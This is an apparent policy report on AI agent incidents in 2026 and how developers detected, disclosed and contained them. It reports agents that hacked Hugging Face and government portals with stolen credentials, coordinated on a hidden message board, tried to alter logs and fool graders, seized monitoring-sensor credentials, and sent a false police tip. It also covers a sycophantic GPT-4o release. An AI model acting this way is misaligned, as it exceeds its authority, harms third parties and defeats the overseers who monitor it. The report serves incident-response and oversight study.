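Early attributions can also be wrong about who was involved. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to clarify that the maintainers of ExploitGym had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment. An unknown third party had set up the outside test application that the agents misused. Hugging Face had by then also revised its description of how long the attack lasted. A protocol that asks for early reports must allow such corrections, or companies will delay reporting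 until they are certain.

### Earlier activity against Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had been active on Hugging Face well before the July breach. According to OpenAI's report, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential on 13 May, and agents created content on the site using other users' credentials on 26 May. The 26 May activity came from an unrelated research job, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it to the breach.

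In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that the May activity had gone further. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, he found that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

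Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach by catching the probing in May. That is plausible even if the two episodes were separate. An investigation in May would probably have led to the message board, and closing it then would have kept later models from training alongside it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But staff who learned of the board at the time of the June alert let the test continue, which is a reason to doubt that finding it earlier would have prevented the breach.

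Outsiders also traced other incidents before OpenAI did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a software package repository, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. Outside researchers usually have to rely on patterns of behaviour. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the May probing matched the known conduct of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". A behavioural match is weaker evidence than a matching credential because another developer's agents might behave similarly. Hegel wants developers to release more data about incidents that affect third parties, which would make such comparisons more reliable.

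The record of events before July relies heavily on OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded the observation in May, the alert on 27 June and the repair after the outage.

### What would have shortened the delays

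The federal key practices and OpenAI's plan overlap on monitoring, but the measures they propose act on different parts of the delay.

| Interval | Length | Measure most likely to have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access on 26 May to the first security alert on 27 June | 32 days | Monitoring of agents' reasoning and messages, with a route from research teams to security staff |
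| First security alert to the Hugging Face intrusion on 11 July | 14 days | A rule that staff pause a test unless they can show the alert is false |
| Start of the intrusion to Hugging Face's detection of it | A few days | Urgent alerts to Hugging Face's staff at weekends |
| Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July to the link with OpenAI on 20 July | 4 days | A channel for comparing technical traces |

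OpenAI is extending what it calls chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated monitors check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. It wants to monitor every job in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

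That estimate has some support. OpenAI found that the models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the software grading them, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to detect. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns an attack it had already studied in detail. The next group of agents may do something OpenAI's monitors do not yet check for, or reveal less in their reasoning.

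A day's warning is also much less than the two weeks OpenAI had after 27 June. The more important change may be its new rule that teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The June alert was real, so the rule should have stopped the test had it been in place. But staff must still judge whether an alert is false, and those who expect hacking during a hacking test could dismiss a similar alert as normal.

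The federal agencies' warning against relying only on AI monitors applies to OpenAI's plan, which depends heavily on them. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate job should touch. According to Johnson, the agencies also recommend that testers search their own systems for places where agents could leave notes and secretly work together. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, so that a message found anywhere else is clearly significant. In July, OpenAI's responders had preserved the package server's storage, so searching it for messages between agents might have revealed the board to the leaders who did not know about it.

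Tamper-resistant logs would have made less difference to the timing, because staff missed the wider pattern while the records were intact. Agents tried to erase or alter records of their work, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. Most of the attempts were aimed at the automated graders, and there was little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Secure logs would matter much more if agents tried to hide from investigators. This is a realistic concern, since on 19 July agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The federal practice on validating and securing monitors addresses that weakness.

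Developers also have to decide what to record before an incident begins. The abstract NIST circulated for its May workshop lists prompt logs and baselines of normal model behaviour among the data responders need in place beforehand. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews comments that companies and research groups sent to NIST, and finds that they already regarded continuous monitoring of agents as essential but immature.

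A channel for reporting incidents to developers could have shortened the last interval, but Hugging Face did not know which developer to contact. It would have had to send its evidence to every major developer, or to an intermediary that could pass it on. Its public notice did not list any servers or accounts that a developer could have searched for.

If Hugging Face had already found the server name by the exchange around 17 July and shared it then, OpenAI could have recognised it up to three days earlier, before agents extended their access inside the company on 19 July. This would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which was over by 13 July. A company that does not yet know who attacked it has good reason not to give evidence to everyone who asks, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on what they will share and whom they will trust with it.

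Agent identification would let investigators tell which agent took an action and who operates it. Inside a developer, the simplest form is a separate login for each agent, so that investigators can trace a log entry to the job responsible. OpenAI has removed the shared login and is building tools to find and halt jobs by the type of agent or test involved. Outside the developer, an agent's messages and web requests could carry a label naming its operator. A label would have done little to help Hugging Face, because agents that have escaped their environment and used other people's accounts can omit it. Labels are more useful when an agent uses an ordinary channel without authorisation. If the false tip from Anthropic's model had carried one, the Philadelphia police could have known its source in July instead of October.

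## How and when governments are told

Once a developer knows that its model has caused an incident, it has to decide which governments to tell and how soon. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union set notification deadlines. But none clearly covered the summer 2026 incidents in which models entered or misused government systems, so the developers mostly chose their own timing.

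### The deadlines

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| SB 53, where death or serious physical injury is imminent | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | The same |
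| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | State authorities (in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services) | 72 hours | Discovery, or enough facts for a reasonable belief | In New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
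| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | The same | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns of its model's involvement | None of its own |

New York and Illinois will give developers much less time than California does, but as Fischer and Presta point out, the shorter deadline will apply to essentially the same few events. California's 24-hour rule is similarly limited to critical safety incidents, and most categories of these require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The warning will therefore usually arrive after the first casualties, though it could still protect other people.

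Under the EU's code, only an initial report is due by the deadlines, so a developer can report on time before it understands what happened. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

All the fixed deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so they do not make detection faster. A company with poor monitoring could report months after an event and still comply. Counting from the event itself would not work, because a developer could miss the deadline before it knew anything had happened. If regulators want faster detection, they have to require better monitoring directly.

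The state fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and these companies probably worry more about bad publicity. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect a big developer's finances, but the AI Office could impose it for a late report only if the reported event met a definition that lawyers still dispute.

Federal investor rules for public companies also set a deadline, which Merken and Scarcella put at four business days after the company itself decides that a cybersecurity incident is material. A break-in at somebody else's website will rarely be material to a company as large as Google.

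Unless lives are at risk, none of these rules requires developers to tell a government that their model has entered its system. OpenAI could have reported the Australian breach to California and the EU without anyone warning the staff in Canberra who ran the system.

### Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events and what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in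 parliament in November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI found the breach during a review of past training and testing that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, notes that the email was five paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI said that a model had read parts of the server's internal files, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. It also offered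 a briefing and supporting evidence.

OpenAI said it had waited so that it could investigate first and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This reason has some merit, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the email it eventually sent was short enough to be a preliminary notice, and OpenAI could probably have sent something similar in August.

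The wait also left the portal open to attack by anyone else who found the vulnerability. Services Australia's staff could still confirm it on 15 September, so it had gone unfixed for about a month after OpenAI learned of it.

The Australian government was slow too:

- **11 September:** Services Australia's security staff, who checked the inbox once a day, saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
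- **14 September:** After a weekend, they began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's head of information security alerted other technology executives.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the vulnerability. The agency also told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute had now heard about the breach, nine days after the email.
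- **22 September:** Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time, even though the email had offered a briefing.

One likely reason is that OpenAI had presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for vulnerability reports. The staff checked whether the weakness existed, as they would with any such tip. OpenAI would have been more helpful if it had told them prominently that a foreign company's AI agent had already broken in, and had told the Signals Directorate at the same time.

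OpenAI had more direct ways to reach the government than a public inbox. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles later said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. If so, the security team's finding had not reached him weeks after the team documented it.

OpenAI and the government had not agreed on who would tell the public. In messages to each other, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, disclosed it on 24 September, Australian time, while he was in New York. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Albanese described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by how late the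 notice came.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company wants to work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local response taskforce. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and admitted to a parliamentary inquiry in October that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

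According to Smalley and Greig, the agents had also breached systems at two state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. OpenAI decided that the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". The institute would still have had good reason to want to know that the agent had been seeking non-public data, even though the phrase may fairly describe what the agent obtained. If a developer applies its own criterion in private, an agency cannot object to the decision because it does not know one was made.

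### Gemini, the visa forms and the false tip

Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The victims were companies, so no government had to repair its own systems. But officials elsewhere could have used an earlier warning, since other developers and laboratories run similar tests.

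Anthropic made its disclosures without being prompted by a reporter. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes models submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw on a server and getting around access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Before publishing, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

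In one of those cases, a model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic could have prevented the later 19 if it had noticed the first and fixed the test. The State Department might also have noticed, but an incomplete application probably looks like one that a person abandoned.

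The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model reached a page for tips about unsolved murders on 18 July. In its tip, the model said it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

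The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on to investigators, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person during the roughly ten weeks before Anthropic noticed, and the police would have had no reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it.

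These cases had little practical effect, and Anthropic considers them much less serious than the hacking incidents it disclosed in July and September. But the Philadelphia case shows how many different authorities a developer may have to notify. A developer would have to notify the police under the AI reporting laws only if someone faced imminent death or serious injury, and a briefing at the White House does not help a detective decide whether to follow up a tip.

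### Where the time went

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case. A dash means that the accounts cited here give no date.

| Case | Event | Developer finds out | Government hears | Public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Gemini and three companies | — | — | — | After nearly two months, following a reporter's question |
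| Anthropic's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | — | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's false tip to police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

Hoefer argues that the Philadelphia episode involves at least three separate intervals. Separating them makes it easier to see what a deadline could change. In the Medicare case, the breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. In Philadelphia, detection took about ten weeks, but Anthropic told the police within roughly two weeks of finding the tip.

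A 72-hour deadline would therefore have helped Australia much more than Philadelphia. Counted from 12 August, it would have moved the Medicare notice to 15 August, almost four weeks earlier, and California's 15-day deadline would have moved it to 27 August. In Philadelphia, either deadline could have saved two weeks at most, while better monitoring could have saved two months. The police understandably complained about detection and reporting together, since the delay looks the same from outside, but the two problems need different remedies.

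These examples hold only if the deadlines applied to the events. The state laws' deadlines almost certainly would not have, because neither event caused death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. To make the Australian notice arrive earlier, lawmakers would have to widen the definition of a covered event as well as shorten the deadline.

### The reporting system in Washington

US federal agencies were among the summer's targets. Besides the visa applications, Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation. After Anthropic's report of 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure and told developers to remedy any harm quickly.

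The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. Emil Michael, the Department of War under secretary and a vice chair, has the job of building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules.

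The charter gives the task force 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. If the count began on the day of the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027, so about ten weeks remained on 5 December. The White House has told developers to report immediately, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta found that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. The ten voluntary practices do tell willing developers which agencies to contact.

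Michael's system will need to specify more than "immediately". Developers have to know whether the time runs from the first alert or from a confirmed finding, which events are too minor to report, and whether telling one agency is enough. Otherwise, a cautious company may report everything while another decides that its own case can wait, and both could say they had followed the instruction.

For now the task force relies on threats. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. According to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Michael went further in an interview, vowing to use executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government, including export controls, which restrict what a company may sell or send abroad.

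Export controls could cost a frontier developer far more than a $1 million fine, so the threat of them may deter a company from hiding something serious. The threat is less convincing when a report is merely late. Officials are unlikely to cut off a leading American company's foreign sales because it took three weeks to report a stray web form, and companies know this. The threat is also tied to cooperation in general rather than to a fixed deadline, so companies must guess what will displease officials. That could lead them to report more, but it could also lead them to tell officials what they think officials want to hear.

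Congress could set a clearer duty to report. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before it causes harm. The bill would cover much of what the state laws leave out, but it was still a proposal as of mid-September.

### The cryptography notice of December 2026

Developers handled a discovery at the end of the year differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government before telling the public. They did not identify the algorithms or explain their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate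 threat to the public.

The government was able to act before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods, and they have brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that, after the US government briefed it, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

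Telling the government first had a benefit here, because a full public explanation could have helped attackers before network operators had time to respond. Careless publication could also have caused a much worse market reaction. Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the companies withheld the details and, according to the Financial Times, the findings did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard common in online finance.

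The public record shows the order of events but little about how quickly they happened. The companies have not said when they made the discoveries or how long they took to contact the government, so outsiders cannot compare the delay with OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare case. Britain's agency also heard from the US government, which is fine for a close ally but would be a poor arrangement for a country that the US did not choose to brief.

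The discovery also differed in kind, because no model had broken its operator's limits and there was no victim whose systems needed repair. The case resembles what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and delays publishing the details. Researchers have done this for decades, so both companies had a familiar procedure to follow.

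### Contacts, relationships and interests

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the companies knew whom to call in Washington but not in Canberra. Better contacts would certainly have helped Australia. A message to the Signals Directorate could have saved five days, and the prime minister's office might not have waited nine. But OpenAI waited at least 29 days before it sent anything. An emergency contact list would have shortened that wait only if the company was holding back because it did not know where to write, and OpenAI has not given that as its reason.

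A prior relationship explains somewhat more. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was already working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. People who speak regularly can share an uncertain finding without writing a formal report, and officials are more likely to understand it. Anthropic used its access to the White House to brief officials on the October cases. But OpenAI's relationship with the Australian government did not help, because nobody used it to disclose the breach, which was still unreported when OpenAI's chief executive met the acting prime minister.

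The companies' interests fit the record better. Reporting the cryptographic findings showed off their models' ability, and neither company had to admit that it had lost control of anything. Both also depend on secure networks, and because each had found weaknesses separately, neither could count on the discovery staying secret. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to tell a foreign government that its agent had broken into a public health system and that its monitoring had missed it for almost two months. A company has reason to confirm every fact before sending that message, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

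Fear of legal trouble may add to the reluctance, though it is hard to tell how much. Fischer and Presta think developers are mostly not responsible when agents hack on their own, because the main US computer crime law requires proof of intent. Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could instead argue that a company recklessly allowed the misconduct. A company's lawyers may well advise it to say little until they know which view will prevail. This is one argument for a safe harbour for candid reports.

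Urgency, rather than self-interest, may explain the timing of these reports. In July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its package server within about two days, and contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials. Telling Hugging Face was hardly in OpenAI's interest, since it helped to expose OpenAI's own role, but the credentials might still have worked, so a delay could have caused further harm. The Medicare breach was already old when staff found it in records, and by August they may have treated it as a past event to document, although the vulnerability was still there. The cryptographic weaknesses were both urgent and flattering to report, so that case doesn't show which mattered more.

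OpenAI had a formal relationship with the EU and knew whom to contact. Having an agreed recipient led OpenAI to file a report on the Hugging Face breach, but the AI Office did not get all the information it wanted. This may be because OpenAI was inexperienced with a new procedure, though a company describing its own failure also has reason to say no more than it has to.

A handful of cases cannot settle the matter, particularly when the one that went well differs from the others in so many ways. Still, contacts and relationships seem to affect how quickly a company tells governments once it has decided to, while its interests and sense of urgency seem to affect when it decides. Governments can cheaply speed up communication by publishing an emergency contact that someone answers at weekends. To get companies to decide sooner, they need a reporting duty that applies even when reporting is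 embarrassing and the incident does not seem urgent. A requirement to send a short initial notice within 72 hours for any unauthorised entry into a government system would have covered the Medicare breach without requiring OpenAI to finish its investigation first.

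## How a model is contained after something goes wrong

Once Services Australia knew about the Medicare breach, it could repair its own portal, but it could not stop OpenAI's agent from trying another portal. Containment, which means stopping or limiting a model's harmful activity, falls mostly to the developer because the developer controls the servers the model runs on.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five groups: restricting who may use a model, how often they may use it, which capabilities they can access and what they may use it for, and shutting the model down. The framework covers models that customers reach through the developer's own servers. Agents that log in to other systems and work unattended for hours have since made it important to also revoke an agent's credentials and stop a training run or test.

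### From blocking a user to stopping a training run

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that the developer built the necessary tools before the incident.

| Measure | Who can do it | Speed | What it breaks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | The developer, or a company whose app runs on the model | Minutes | Service for those users, including any blocked by mistake | Unblock them |
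| Limit rate or features | The developer | Minutes to hours | Products that need heavy use or the missing feature | Lift the limit |
| Add filters | The developer, or a customer for its own app | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained filter | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Adjust or remove the filter |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them, including a victim | Minutes, once somebody knows which ones | Legitimate work that uses the same login | Issue new ones |
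| Roll back to an earlier model | The developer | About a day | Improvements in the newer version and products tuned to it | Release a repaired version |
| Withdraw the model | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts it | Hours | Every product that depends on it | Restore access after repairs |
| Stop training or testing | The developer, or the owner of the data centre | Minutes to hours | Nothing for customers at first, though later releases may slip | Resume from a saved copy |

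Blocking users works when a few people are causing the harm and the developer knows who they are. People who reach the model through another company's app are harder to identify, because that company holds their details. If the developer cannot tell who is responsible, it can switch to an allowlist, which cuts off everyone except customers it has already vetted, such as a hospital. However, an attacker may be able to take over a trusted account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company withdraws its model completely for this reason.

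Rate limits reduce the harm a model can do in an hour and, as Tech Policy Press notes, can give staff time to work out what is happening. In another invented scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some users then run agents that try to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers in fields such as energy and emergency services, but it takes several months to identify the culprits and lift the limit again. Startups whose products depend on the higher limit might not survive that long.

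Removing features can be more precise. A developer can limit how much text a model takes into account, stop customers from retraining it, or take away its web browser and other tools. Removing tools is particularly useful against agents, since a model without network access cannot break into a server. It can still answer questions, so customers who only use it as a chatbot would notice little.

Filters block particular requests or outputs, such as working malware, but Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. A developer can also retrain the model to refuse, but this takes longer, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them.

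Credentials are harder to deal with because different organisations may control them. In July 2026, OpenAI could revoke its own agents' credentials, but only Hugging Face could revoke the ones the agents had stolen from it. A shared login like the one OpenAI's research jobs used also makes containment less precise, because revoking it stops every job that relies on it.

The victim of an intrusion has to contain it from its own side, often before it knows whose model is involved. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US cybersecurity agency had issued guidance on containing such intrusions for government agencies and critical infrastructure operators.

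A model gets harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Few businesses could have depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate to withdraw a model once many products rely on it, because customers may leave for competitors and, in some industries, an outage could lead to deaths. They recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model and agree on fallbacks with customers in advance.

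A developer can also shut a model down more drastically by cutting the power to the machines, banning any new release until an independent review, or destroying the model. Only destroying the model is irreversible, and it could also destroy evidence. None of these measures affects copies held elsewhere, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can never recall it.

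Stopping a training run doesn't immediately affect customers, since the model isn't in use yet. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can normally resume where they stopped. But if the model learned the bad behaviour during training, the latest copies will have it too, and the developer may need to return to a much earlier one. OpenAI's agents that trained while the secret message board was available are an example of this problem.

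Developers must also decide which measures should trigger automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure could spread rapidly and manual ones where the decision needs careful thought. The industry has not agreed on when to use each. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

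Tests are the obvious place to start using automatic shutdown, because a false alarm there wastes some computing time, while one in a deployed model could disconnect a hospital. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to begin pausing tests, which software could have paused within minutes.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented withdrawal of a widely used model involved GPT-4o, which in April 2025 was the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI described what happened in posts on 29 April and 2 May.

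OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. For the update, the company changed how it trained the model to please users, partly by adding a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version was extremely sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

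Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

Staff watched the early results for two days and, by Sunday 27 April, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without changing the model itself. On Monday 28 April, they began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

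OpenAI finished the rollback about four days after it finished the release. Moving users back took only one of those days, and OpenAI spent most of the rest establishing that it had a problem. A test for sycophancy before release would have helped more than faster rollback tools. Issuing new instructions first was still sensible, because they protected users while engineers prepared the slower but more reliable rollback.

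The rollback disrupted customers little. They lost whatever the update had improved, but they got back a version they had been using a few days earlier. Withdrawing a model that people have used for months can be more disruptive. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one in April 2025 because a single update had caused the fault. If a developer discovers that several versions have had a dangerous ability, it may have to withdraw all of them.

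### Who may order containment

OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o without a government order, and developers have likewise acted on their own in most incidents since. Containment is harder when the developer disagrees that its model is dangerous, or agrees but does not want to lose the revenue.

The European Union has the most explicit power to contain a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that refuses risks the same heavy fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

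The procedure suits a lasting danger better than an emergency. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may end in binding commitments. Article 93 sets no deadline of hours or days for these steps. The power also applies to models on the EU market, so it would be a weak basis for stopping a test of an unreleased model in California.

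European data protection authorities can act faster when personal data is involved. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority. The order was based on privacy law, so the same approach might not work against a model that could design a weapon but didn't violate privacy law.

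California's SB 53 does not give officials the power to order a model shut down. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them if they fail to follow it. If a developer had promised to withdraw a model in certain circumstances and then did not, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. A developer could avoid this penalty by making vaguer promises. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

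New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten act dropped that ban. In either state, somebody could still seek a court order under more general law, though the case would be slow and its outcome uncertain.

US federal officials have shown that they can take a model offline without a new statute. In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the export controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between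 Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Americans also lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality.

This makes Emil Michael's later threat of export controls more believable, but export controls are poorly suited to many incidents. They restrict foreign access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside an American company's own tests, so a ban on foreign customers would not have stopped them. The controls can also take a useful model away from defenders. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the June directive, arguing that it could help America's adversaries.

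The US government also has narrower options. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous product from their networks, as it did in early 2024 with remote-access software made by Ivanti. Such an order protects the government but not the product's other users. The Trump administration has also set up a framework for frontier models that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether officials could use it to withdraw one.

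### Proposals before Congress

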